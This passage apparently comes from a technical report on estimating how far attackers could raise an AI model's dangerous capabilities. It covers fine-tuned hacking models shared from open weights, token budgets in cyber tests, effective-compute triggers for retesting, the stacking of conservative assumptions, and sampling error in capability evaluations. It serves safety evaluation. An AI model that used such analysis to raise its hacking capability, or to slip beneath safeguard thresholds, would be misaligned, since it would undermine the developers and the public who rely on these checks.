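The example treats each attacker separately, but a professional team can publish its modified model, which ordinary users can then download and run. Tse and colleagues consider this interaction between groups more important than any group alone.

Suppose there are 200 attackers, six of them in the top group, and each of those six has a 10% chance of publishing the modified model. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. If one does, everyone has a model that scores 70; otherwise, the average stays at about 43. The overall mean rises to about 56, and the 95% upper value is 70. Even if each of the six had only a 2% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one did would be 11%, and the upper value would still be 70.

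So sharing can make the upper tail realistic, but only if the people with the best version are willing to share it. People have already published many versions without refusals, but a state agency or criminal group that has spent millions of dollars on a better hacking model has good reasons to keep it secret. Added ability may be more likely to come from a legitimate company that publishes a specialist model for biology or security testing. Wallace and colleagues recognize that such work could produce dangerous ability as a by-product, and METR's start-up example is of this kind.

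A realistic analyst should estimate how good the best *published* fine-tuned version is likely to become, and treat secret versions separately. If a single attack could kill thousands of people, one secret version might justify suspending the release. For common fraud, the number of users matters much more.

### Releases that nobody can recall

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that a developer cannot withdraw an open model when someone finds a new way to misuse it. The paper also cautions that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety.

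Released weights cannot be recalled, so the estimate has to cover years of fine-tuning attempts. If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody publishes a version scoring 70, the chance over five years is about 41%. An estimate based only on the methods available on release day will be too low.

One reply is that old models become less important. By the time someone turns a 2026 model into a good hacking tool, a newer open model may do the same work without fine-tuning, and defenders may have fixed the flaws the older model could exploit. The original release would then have added little risk. This is a fair point about any single release, but every developer can make it by pointing to other developers' models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could gradually reach High or Critical capability without any one of them adding much. Stelling and colleagues have a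 similar concern about companies that measure their risk relative to competitors.

Because a developer can't take back published weights, it is often worth waiting for more evidence. If the developer in the example delays the weights for three months, users, including defenders who want to run the model on their own computers, lose three months of benefits. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI first gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3, then opened access more widely, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Some of the framework's contributors work at Z.AI, so this is partly the company's account of its own release.

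A staged release helps the developer estimate what attackers could gain from fine-tuning only if someone fine-tunes the model during the delay. After three months of ordinary use through a hosted service, the developer would know how people prompt the model, but not whether a well-funded team could raise its score from 40 to 70 by fine-tuning it.

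## How much to allow for more compute and later progress

Three months after a test, the developer may be training a stronger model, and users may have found better ways to use the old one. In the hacking example, a single line, "progress before the next test", combined three separate allowances for such changes. The bounding analyst added 5 points for that line, and the best-estimate analyst added 1.

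| Allowance for | What changes | When a developer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| A larger training run | The model itself | It will keep training before the next full test |
| More inference compute | How much computing the model does on each task | Users can spend more per task than the testers did |
| Better tools and methods | The prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning added to a finished model | The model will stay in use after the test |

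A released model can still improve, but only through bigger inference budgets and better tools and methods, so the allowance for it should not be based on a forecast for the developer's next model.

### Effective compute

Raw training compute is a poor measure of how far a model has advanced since the last test, because better algorithms can produce a stronger model from the same compute. Effective compute includes these algorithmic gains. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic defined a K-fold increase in effective compute as the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from training the older model with K times as much compute. If a developer uses three times the compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

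To estimate the multiple, researchers need a few models that differ mainly in how much compute went into them. They plot the scores against the logarithm of compute, draw a line through the points, and read off how much compute the old method would need to match the new score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, did this for a technique that raised a math score by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the compute had scored 20 points higher without the technique. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the technique was worth a multiple of:

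200^(8/20) ≈ 8

On the same line, a fourfold increase in compute adds about 5 points.

The measured gain depends heavily on the test. When Davidson and colleagues applied this method to a model that Google had fine-tuned on scientific papers, the gain was 5 on one set of math problems and 1,700 on a harder set. They regard some of these figures as implausibly high. If extra training compute does little to raise scores on a test, almost any improvement on it produces a very large gain. Anthropic planned to use a weighted mixture of coding, science and other relevant data, which should make the number steadier, but someone still has to choose the weights. The company called the measurement an open research question.

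### Anthropic's intervals and buffers

Anthropic built its first allowance into the definition of the stricter ASL-3 level in its original policy of September 2023. A model belonged at that level if it could do certain dangerous things immediately, or after further work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. The allowance covered only the best techniques the company knew about at the time. Anthropic also described testing at regular intervals as training compute increased.

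The scoring added another buffer. According to Davidson and colleagues, Anthropic gave a model credit for a task if it succeeded 10% of the time, and considered a threshold met when the model got credit for half the tasks. At a 10% success rate, ten independent attempts give about a 65% chance of at least one success.

By May 2025, a fourfold increase in effective compute since the last fully assessed model triggered a new full assessment at Anthropic. The other trigger was six months of better elicitation, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because it had no good way to measure the improvements themselves. It also wanted some safety margin in case someone stole the model or modified it through a fine-tuning service in the months after the test, but said such effects were very difficult to estimate.

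The factor of four determined when the next test was due and was not a safety margin. If a model is only a factor of two below a threshold, a fourfold increase is too long to wait before testing again. Anthropic allowed for this by letting its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, limit further training when a model was just below a threshold.

The pace of progress determined which condition came first. Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, and 81-fold if progress doubles in speed. At the normal pace, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would come first. At the doubled pace, it takes less than four months, and effective compute would grow ninefold between tests if a developer tested only every six months.

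Anthropic now uses this example to define when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Its Risk Reports have replaced the requirement to show that each model is far enough below a threshold. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds still allow for progress between tests.

### Inference budgets in cyber tests

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on each task, to keep costs down. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million let models solve about another 8% of the tasks. Success rates increased roughly with the logarithm of the limit, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

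Suppose the 40% in the hacking example came from a test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and each doubling of the limit adds 4 points. The same model would score about 57% with 50 million tokens and 61% with 100 million, crossing the 60% threshold without any new tool, fine-tuning or jailbreak. A 60% threshold therefore means little unless the developer also states the token budget.

Attackers could easily afford these budgets. At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost AISI around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Testing costs more in total because evaluators must run many tasks several times each, while an attacker may care about only one task.

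A score is still a lower bound if it is rising when the tokens run out. To check for this, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each model gained from the last doubling of its budget. They counted a curve as nearly flat if it rose by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Test | Largest budget | Models still improving |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's short cyber tasks | 50 million tokens | All 10 |
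| The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | 100 million | 3 of 5 |
| TerminalBench, work in a computer terminal | 10 million | All 6 |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 10 million | None of 6 |

On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve probably flattened because the model got stuck, and Claude Mythos Preview's because it had already completed most of the steps. AISI found that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. A flat curve near the top of a test may only mean that little is left to gain on that test.

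More tokens help much less on some other tests. Nearly doubling the usual maximum token budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, added only 0.3 percentage points. Increasing the budget tenfold on FrontierMath added about 12 points on average, but the gain varied widely between models. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

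With a small token budget, agents also fail the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. No model completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Every model would therefore have failed it in a test limited to 2.5 million.

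MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* is more reassuring. In its data, models from every release period eventually stopped improving with more tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any inference budget. AISI's curves may also flatten beyond the budgets it tried. But even MIRI's figures imply that inference can replace a lot of training. Cutting training compute by a factor of 10 takes about 25 times as much inference compute. At that rate, an attacker could match a fourfold increase in training compute by using about seven times as many tokens, as long as the curve was still rising.

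Developers can measure most of this allowance instead of assuming it, by raising the budget until the score flattens or the cost exceeds what attackers in the threat scenario would pay. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, suggests looking for the budget with the lowest cost per success. That budget helps estimate how cheaply criminals could run many attacks, but it is too low for an attacker who needs to succeed only once and doesn't mind paying more.

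### Better tools after release

Davidson and colleagues reviewed 14 techniques for improving a finished model, including web browsing, step-by-step prompting and agent scaffolds. Most raised test scores more than using five times the training compute would have, and some more than using 20 times as much. In one case, a small model wrote 100 answers to each math problem and a second, specially trained model picked the best. Together they beat a model trained with about 26 times as much compute.

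Adding a technique typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though some techniques made the model 100 or more times as expensive to run. On these figures, the gain from a single good technique could exceed Anthropic's fourfold interval. The comparison is rough because most of the techniques helped with a narrow range of tasks, while effective compute is supposed to measure progress across many.

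These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other papers, which may have used tests that made the new technique look better than it was, and the models were from the GPT-4 generation or earlier. Since then, developers have built some of the gains into the models. Newer models reason step by step without being asked, as AISI notes, so an evaluator who adds an allowance for step-by-step prompting would count the same gain twice.

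Researchers now have measurements on recent models, such as AISI's token curves, its two-week effort to improve a cyber agent, and ARC Prize's comparison of two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra. Each applies to particular models and tasks, and researchers have not replaced the old estimates with one new multiple. The advice from Davidson and colleagues to use the best available techniques and then leave a buffer for later ones has held up better than their numerical estimates.

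### What a six-month buffer covers

For the next model, analysts often forecast from a trend in time horizons, which are the lengths of task, in skilled human working time, that models can complete at a given success rate. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows over six months by a factor of:

2^(6/D)

Suppose today's best model can do 2-hour hacking tasks and the developer has set its threshold at 6 hours, three times as long.

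| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Horizon after six months | Time to reach 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 3.6 hours | 11 months |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 hours | 6.3 months |
| 89 days | 4.1 times | About 8 hours | 4.6 months |

The developer could wait six months for the next test at either of the slower rates, but not at the fastest. Faster progress means a bigger change between six-monthly tests, and it uses up a threefold margin sooner. A developer that never updates its testing interval or its margin, whichever it relies on, will therefore become less cautious as progress speeds up.

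Estimates of the trend have changed by this much in practice. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time for cyber tasks was 8 months, which implies growth of about 1.7 times in six months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, which implies growth of about 2.4 times in six months. AISI calculates a doubling time of about 4 months from METR's software tests.

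The token budget affects the trend too. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon doubles every 4 months at the small budget, a 60% steeper trend means it doubles every 2.5 months at the large one, and grows 5.3 times in six months instead of 2.8 times. An analyst who forecasts from small-budget tests and then adds today's gain from a larger budget will underestimate the next model, because newer models benefit more from extra tokens.

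### Forecasting with an uncertain doubling time

A best-estimate analyst would use a range of doubling times. Suppose his central estimate is 4 months, with a 5% chance that the true figure is below 3. If the horizon is 2 hours now, his best estimate for six months from now is 5.7 hours. His 95% upper value is 8 hours, because a 3-month doubling time would quadruple the horizon over that period.

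This range covers only the trend, and individual models can be above or below it. The analyst can combine the two uncertainties by counting in doublings. He expects 1.5 doublings in six months. If the uncertainty about the trend has a standard deviation of 0.3 doublings and the scatter of individual models has one of 0.5, the combined standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.5²), or about 0.58. The 95% upper value is about 2.5 doublings, which is a horizon of 11 hours. The next model has a 44% chance of exceeding the 6-hour threshold, even though the best estimate is below it.

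AISI tested how much its estimate of the doubling time depended on individual models by leaving out one at a time. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 2.3 to 2.8 times in six months. This narrow range shows only that no single past model determined the trend. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, and AISI could not say whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster one.

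The analyst could include the possibility of such a jump in his forecast. If there is a 10% chance that the next model does four times as well as he predicts, his 95% upper value rises from 11 hours to about 23. If the chance is 4%, the upper value is about 14 hours. The result depends heavily on whether the chance of a jump is slightly above or below 5%, and nobody can determine that from a handful of models. An analyst who wants a conservative bound could assume the jump will happen and plan for 23 hours, but she would have to guess how large the jump would be.

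Past jumps are also hard to measure. AISI's short cyber tasks include only six that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, so AISI could tell that the model was well above the trend but not how far above. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A developer that retested only when the next named model came out would have missed that improvement.

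## What happens when conservative assumptions are stacked

When an analyst combines pessimistic allowances for elicitation, fine-tuning and later progress, the total can be far more pessimistic than she intended. The British nuclear guide from the Safety Directors Forum illustrates this with an accident that releases radioactive material into the air. A worker's dose depends on how much material there is, what fraction escapes, and what fraction of that gets through the filters and other barriers. If the analyst sets each of these ten times higher than her best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times her best estimate (10 × 10 × 10).

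Most safety professionals would consider that excessive, according to the guide, but analysts often don't notice it. Each input looks reasonable by itself, and different specialists may have supplied them. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) also calls the effect "creeping safety".

### Cases from British nuclear sites

At one British site, analysts overestimated the radiation from fuel as it moved up a ramp. The operator installed an interlock, a door lock controlled by a radiation detector, to keep people out while fuel was on the ramp. When staff tested it by bringing fuel up the ramp, the door still opened. The equipment was working properly, but the radiation was too weak to trigger it or be a safety concern.

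Another company routinely calculated both a worst-case and a best-estimate dose. For radioactive material that enters the body, the worst case was about 200 times higher. When the company reviewed the best estimate, it found so many cautious assumptions that it judged even this lower figure conservative enough. The worst case was therefore more than 200 times a realistic dose, though nobody had worked out how much more.

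A calculation meant to be realistic can still be conservative because of its formula. To estimate a worker's yearly risk of death, analysts often multiply the dose to the most exposed worker in each accident by 0.05 deaths per sievert and by the accident's frequency, then add up the results. This assumes that every worker is present for every accident. A site typically needs five shift workers to have one there at all times, so this assumption alone overstates each shift worker's risk about fivefold.

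Extra caution about one danger can also create another. Designers of a tank for self-heating radioactive liquid gave it enough cooling for the hottest liquid they expected. The four cooling coils turned out to be too powerful, so operators shut two down. Reviewers later realized that a disused coil could leak and fill with radioactive liquid, which would flow out past the shielding if someone reopened the coil. The operators withdrew the instructions for reopening it before anyone was exposed.

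### Why three 95th percentiles make a 99.8th

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the result is the product of n independent factors, each with a lognormal distribution, which suits quantities that can't be negative and are occasionally very large. The logarithm of each factor then follows a bell curve. Suppose these curves all have the same standard deviation, σ.

The 95th percentile of each factor is then 1.645σ above its median on the logarithmic scale. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so multiplying all n of the 95th percentiles gives a value 1.645nσ above the median of the product. But the standard deviation of the product's logarithm is only σ√n, because high values of some factors tend to offset low values of others. The number of standard deviations between the stacked value and the median is therefore:

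1.645nσ / (σ√n) = 1.645√n

| Factors | Percentile of the stacked value | Chance that the truth is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95th | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 99th | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 99.8th | 1 in 450 |
| 5 | 99.99th | 1 in 8,500 |
| 10 | 99.99999th | 1 in 10 million |

Having ten factors is not unusual. The nuclear guide lists twelve kinds of assumption used to calculate the public's dose from an airborne release, including the weather, people's breathing rates and how much local food they eat.

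The stacked value's percentile doesn't show how large the overstatement is, so Cullen's *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1994) also uses the ratio of the stacked value to the true value at the chosen percentile. If the 95th percentile of each of three factors is ten times its median, the stacked value is 1,000 times the median of the product. The true 95th percentile is 10^√3, or about 54, times the median, so stacking overstates it by a factor of 19. If each 95th percentile is only twice the median, the stacked value is 8 times the median of the product and the true 95th percentile is 3.3 times, so the factor is 2.4. The stacked value is at the 99.8th percentile in both cases.

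### Measured cases from polluted land

Researchers have compared stacked estimates with simulations of the full range of possible values, mostly for polluted land in the United States. In *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, Burmaster and Harris (1993) argued that the EPA's instructions for its cleanup program, Superfund, combined so many cautious assumptions that they led to much stricter cleanups than the agency's goal required. That goal was for no more than 5 to 10% of the exposed population to face a cancer risk above the target after a cleanup.

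*Monte Carlo Simulation in Environmental Risk Assessment* (Poulter, 1998) describes an example in which New Jersey's environmental agency used upper-bound values for three exposure factors to assess the cancer risk from swallowing soil that contained chloroform. The result was 8.3 in a million. In a simulation, the 95th percentile was 0.95 in a million, almost nine times lower. If the target were one in a million, the strict end of the EPA's range, the site would need a cleanup under the first estimate but not the second.

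Stacking does not always have such a large effect. Poulter also cites Roy Smith's study of a Superfund site, which followed the EPA's instructions and got results close to the simulated 95th percentile. One possible reason is that assessors use average values for some inputs, such as body weight, and pessimistic values only for others. Cullen examined five published simulations and found that caution compounded greatly in some and much less in others.

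In 1994, Finkel saw little evidence that the EPA's estimates were generally far above the 95th or 99th percentile. He also separated two complaints that critics tended to combine. One is that officials deliberately choose too high a percentile, such as the 99.9th, which is a disagreement about how cautious to be. The other is that officials ask for the 95th percentile and unknowingly get the 99.9th, which is an error by their own standard. Stacking causes the second problem, so even people who want a great deal of caution have reason to correct it.

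### One or two pessimistic inputs

An analyst who can't run a full simulation can get a rough answer by being pessimistic about only a few inputs. The British guide recommends setting some inputs, typically two, near their 95th percentile and the rest at their means. This rule is adapted from a US government bulletin by Kamiar Jamali, who suggested being pessimistic about one or two inputs.

Jamali (2015), in *Achieving reasonable conservatism in nuclear safety analyses*, favors the mean for lopsided distributions, as the guide does. If a lognormal factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, its mean is about 2.7 times its median. The product of three such means is about 19 times the product of the three medians. Careless stacking can therefore also make a realistic-looking estimate too low. If an analyst multiplies the three medians and calls the result a best estimate, it will be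 far below the average outcome.

The formulas above show how well the rule works for three independent factors.

| Values multiplied | Percentile if each factor's 95th percentile is twice its median | Percentile if it is ten times its median |
|---|---|---|
| Three medians | 50th | 50th |
| Three means | 64th | 89th |
| One 95th percentile and two means | 88th | 96th |
| Two 95th percentiles and one mean | 98th | 99th |
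| Three 95th percentiles | 99.8th | 99.8th |

One pessimistic value is enough to reach the 95th percentile when the distributions are wide. When they are narrow, one falls short and two go slightly beyond it, though with ten narrow factors two give the 94th percentile. The rule is a reasonable shortcut, but an analyst who knows the spreads well enough to check it could calculate the 95th percentile directly.

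### Stacking the gains for an AI model

To apply this to a hacking score, the analyst needs a suitable unit. Multiplying percentages can give an impossible score, like the 181% in one forecast for GPT-6 Astra. Adding percentage points can do the same when a model already scores 90%.

The compute-equivalent gain, which expresses each improvement as a multiple of training compute, avoids this problem. With invented figures, an assessment might look like this:

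| Source of improvement | Median gain | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompting and tools | 4 times | 16 times |
| Fine-tuning by attackers | 2 times | 8 times |
| Progress before the next test | 2 times | 8 times |
| All three multiplied | 16 times | 1,024 times |

Each gain's 95th percentile is four times its median. If the gains are independent and lognormal, the 95th percentile of the total gain is 16 × 4^√3, or about 177 times. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives 1,024 times, which is almost six times too high.

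The analyst then has to convert these multiples back into a score. Suppose each doubling of effective compute adds 2.5 percentage points, and the model scored 40% on the test.

| Estimate | Effective compute | Doublings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 16 times | 4 | 50% |
| True 95th percentile | 177 times | 7.5 | 59% |
| Stacked 95th percentiles | 1,024 times | 10 | 65% |

Overstating compute sixfold raises the final estimate by only 6 percentage points. But if the threshold for stronger safeguards is 60%, the stacked estimate would trigger them even though the true 95th percentile is below the threshold.

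Adding points has the same effect, so it must have inflated the bounding analyst's original total of 70. Her allowances for prompting, fine-tuning and progress were 9, 7 and 4 points higher than the best-estimate analyst's figures. If she accepts his figures as typical and treats each of her own as the 95th percentile of an independent normal distribution, their combined excess is √(9² + 7² + 4²), or about 12 points, instead of 20. Her 95% upper value is then about 62 instead of 70.

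She would still recommend stronger safeguards, since 62 is above the threshold. His upper value was 58, so about 8 of the 12 points between their results came from stacking. The other 4 came from a disagreement about how uncertain the gains are, which only evidence about the gains can settle.

### When the gains rise together

All of these calculations assume that a large gain from prompting says nothing about the gain from fine-tuning. But a model with a lot of ability that the tests missed might improve unusually far with either. If every pair of factors has a correlation of ρ on the logarithmic scale, the stacked value is this many standard deviations above the median:

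1.645√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

This reduces to the earlier formula when the factors are uncorrelated. If they are fully correlated, they all reach their high values together, so stacking them adds no excess.

| Correlation between the three gains | Percentile of the stacked score of 65% | True 95th percentile of the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.8th | 59% |
| 0.5 | 97.8th | 62% |
| 1 | 95th | 65% |

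In this example, any correlation above about 0.17 pushes the true 95th percentile over the threshold for stronger safeguards. A developer with records of 12 earlier models could not tell whether the correlation was that high, because an estimate from so few models has a standard error of about 0.3. Poulter notes that simulations usually assume independent inputs and may need adjusting when the inputs are correlated.

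Attackers are another reason to be careful about assuming independence. A capable attacker deliberately combines the best prompt with the best fine-tuning method, so the analyst should not discount that combination as an unlikely coincidence. In Poulter's example of contaminated soil, by contrast, the children who swallow the most soil are unlikely to swallow only the most contaminated soil, so a calculation that combines both extremes describes almost nobody.

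The evaluator may still be unsure how much the best prompt and the best fine-tuning method achieve. She should combine these uncertainties statistically, because the attacker can't choose those amounts, and if her estimate of one is too low, her estimate of the other may be too high. Much of the argument over stacking in AI depends on separating the methods an attacker can choose from the facts about the model that nobody can choose.

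### Gains that overlap or reinforce each other

Correlation measures whether the separate gains from two improvements tend to be large in the same model, not how much the improvements achieve when used together.

The gains from different techniques may overlap. Suppose a prompt makes the model check its work, and fine-tuning teaches it the same habit. If the prompt alone is worth as much as four times the training compute, and fine-tuning alone as much as twice, using both might still be worth only four times. In the AI example, the median score would fall from 50% to 47.5%. Researchers who measure each technique separately against the same basic setup will count the shared gain twice.

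Other improvements reinforce each other. Suppose an attack requires finding a software flaw and then exploiting it, and the model has a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, so its overall chance is 1%. A new tool raises the chance of finding a flaw to 90%, and fine-tuning raises the chance of exploiting it to 90%. Either improvement alone brings the overall chance to 9%, but together they bring it to 81%. An analyst who added the two gains of 8 percentage points to the original 1% would have predicted 17%. Newer models and larger token budgets also seem to reinforce each other in AISI's cyber tests.

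No formula for combining separate gains works for both kinds of case. Where possible, testers should measure the combined gain directly by giving the fine-tuned model the best tools and a large token budget in the same test. OpenAI did part of this when it trained gpt-oss for biology with access to a web browser. Analysts would still have to forecast later progress, but they would have one or two uncertain factors to combine instead of three or four.

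### One omitted factor

Stacked caution can give false reassurance when the analysis leaves something out. The nuclear guide describes a safety case for a facility known to have had two fires in ten years. The safety case assumed a rate of one fire in 10,000 years, on the grounds that new precautions would prevent any more. The recorded rate was 2,000 times higher, so this one optimistic input would more than cancel three others that were each ten times too pessimistic. The precautions may have made fires rarer, but a fire could still start in a way that nobody had seen there.

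An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake by overlooking the harness. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 36 points between two harnesses at the same effort setting. If a better harness added that much to the hacking score of 50%, and the gain did not overlap with the others, the model would score 86%. The stacked estimate of 65% would then be much too low, even though every allowance in it was pessimistic.

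A defender of stacking can reply, as Finkel suggested in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, that conservative assumptions at some stages may make up for stages the analysis omits. The extra caution in Appendix K made up for its omission of crumbling reactor fuel. In the AI example, the stacked bound is 6 points above the true 95th percentile, which is enough to cover a small omission.

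The size of this reserve does not depend on what the analyst left out. For n factors of equal spread, the excess is proportional to n − √n, so it is zero for one factor and grows as the list gets longer. An analyst who lists only one factor gets no reserve, despite probably having omitted much more than an analyst who lists ten and gets a large one. A separate allowance labeled "omitted factors" would at least let others see its size and dispute it.

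It would also make it harder to use the same reserve twice. The Safety Directors Forum warns that people may cite one piece of conservatism in response to a series of new problems until there is none left. Suppose a developer has allowed 30 points for missed ability. A new scaffold then adds 12 points, someone's fine-tuning adds 11, and a larger token budget adds 10. The developer might dismiss each gain because it is below 30, but if the gains don't overlap, they total 33 and exceed the allowance. To avoid this, the developer has to subtract each gain from the allowance as it appears and record what remains.

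### When stacking overstates the result

Even when the factors are independent and the list is complete, stacking may exaggerate very little if one factor dominates. Suppose one factor's 95th percentile is ten times its median, and two others have 95th percentiles only 1.6 times theirs. The stacked value is about 26 times the median of the product, while the true 95th percentile is 11 times that median. Stacking therefore overstates the 95th percentile by a factor of 2.3, compared with 19 if all three factors were as uncertain as the first. If fine-tuning is by far the largest unknown for an open model, being pessimistic about everything else will not change the result much.

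The inputs may also be less pessimistic than the analyst thinks. If three independent factors have equal spreads and each chosen value has a 20% chance of being too low, the combined result falls at about the 93rd percentile. Using the 83rd percentile of each factor would bring it to the 95th. This is one way to make sense of Finkel's claim that a series of conservative steps can still produce a reasonable estimate. Stacking overstates the result most when there are many independent factors with similar spreads and each value is as extreme as the analyst says it is.

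One fixed set of pessimistic assumptions can therefore be too strict for one case and barely cautious for another. Finkel cites the assumption that the most exposed person near a waste site lives at its boundary, directly in the path of the pollution. This is nearly true at some sites, but at others the nearest home is hundreds of yards away. Similarly, a developer that applied the multiple of 1,024 to every model might greatly overstate what attackers could add to a model that testers had already fine-tuned and equipped with good tools, and understate what attackers could add to one tested only with simple prompts.

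## Whether the uncertainty of a capability estimate can be quantified

The corrected percentiles in the stacking examples are only as accurate as the spreads used to calculate them, and those spreads were invented. Evaluators can calculate one part of the uncertainty, sampling error, directly from real test results using long-established statistical methods. This error comes from running a limited number of tasks and attempts.

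### Sampling error

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 60 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 4.9%, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 4.9%. (The arithmetic is the same as for the 59 runs in reactor analysis.) At a rate of 4.9%, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 63%.

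Smaller samples give much wider intervals. On one of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks, a model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 65%. With five attempts, an attacker would succeed at least once about 30% of the time if the true success rate were at the bottom of that interval, and almost always if it were at the top. Kimi K3's single completion in ten attempts gives an interval of 0.3% to 45%, so the difference between one and three completions could easily be chance. If a model completed the attack in 30 of 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to 21% to 40%.

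A common shortcut takes the measured success rate plus or minus about two standard errors, but it fails for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a model succeeds in none of 60 attempts, the shortcut gives a success rate of 0% with no uncertainty.

Sampling error can also change a decision. In the hacking example, the best-estimate analyst gave an estimate of 50 with a standard deviation of 5 points, which might reflect only uncertainty about prompting and fine-tuning. If the measured score of 40 came from 100 independent tasks, sampling adds a standard error of 4.9 points. The combined standard deviation is then 7, and the 95% upper value rises from 58 to about 61.5, which is over the threshold of 60. With 400 tasks, the upper value would be about 59, which is under the threshold.

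### Tasks that come in clusters

These formulas assume that results are independent of one another, but a model that solves one task will often solve others like it. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's tests of 26 AI models on 228 software tasks, which belong to only 79 families of similar tasks. They call the independence assumption "certainly wrong" but add that the curves fitted under it may still be right.

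Suppose the 100 hacking tasks come in 20 families of five, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the score is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if the tasks were independent, so the 100 tasks provide about as much information as 33 independent ones.

Results from repeated attempts at one task can be even less independent. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third and was inconsistent on the rest. If the 60 failures came from ten attempts at each of six tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task, the testers have only six independent results. The share of similar tasks that the model can solve could then be as high as 39%.

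METR allows for clustering by resampling its data in three stages. It repeatedly draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks, and recalculates the result after each full draw. The spread of the results gives the interval. This works well for a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, but evaluators also have to choose the tasks, score the attempts and convert the scores into an estimate of ability.

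### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then assumes that a model's chance of success on a task of length t is:

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the model's record.

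Fitting the curves can introduce errors even when the data are correct. METR (2026) announced in March that its program had included an extra term that made the curves too shallow. Removing the term lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tested how much other defensible changes affected the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, the top-scoring model it had evaluated at the time.

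| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12 hours |
| Assume success on every task under 15 minutes | 9 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Adjust for those errors and leave out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because a better record gives a lower horizon. The standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When a model fails a few of these tasks, the program fits a shallower curve, which also predicts more success on very long tasks.

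Most of the alternatives that METR considered reasonable gave results inside the original interval, which was already wide. The choice of tasks alone often made it extend a factor of two in each direction. This is encouraging for best estimates, because the quantified uncertainty covered the effects of most of the choices that the calculation had left out.

An attacker who can retry, however, may care less about the 50% horizon than about the 10% horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes only 10% of the time. The first row's curve implies a 10% horizon of roughly 480 hours for Opus 4.6, while the second row's implies less than 100, so a choice that changes the 50% horizon by a quarter can change the 10% horizon about fivefold. METR's longest task takes less than 30 hours, so its data can't show which estimate is closer.

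The human times are another weak point. METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, raising the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

In a blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how uncertainty in the human completion times affects the estimates. Treating these times as uncertain widened the intervals by only 14%, because random errors across many tasks partly cancel out. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The estimated rate of progress is therefore more reliable than the horizons themselves,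 but a developer needs a model's horizon to decide whether it has passed a threshold.

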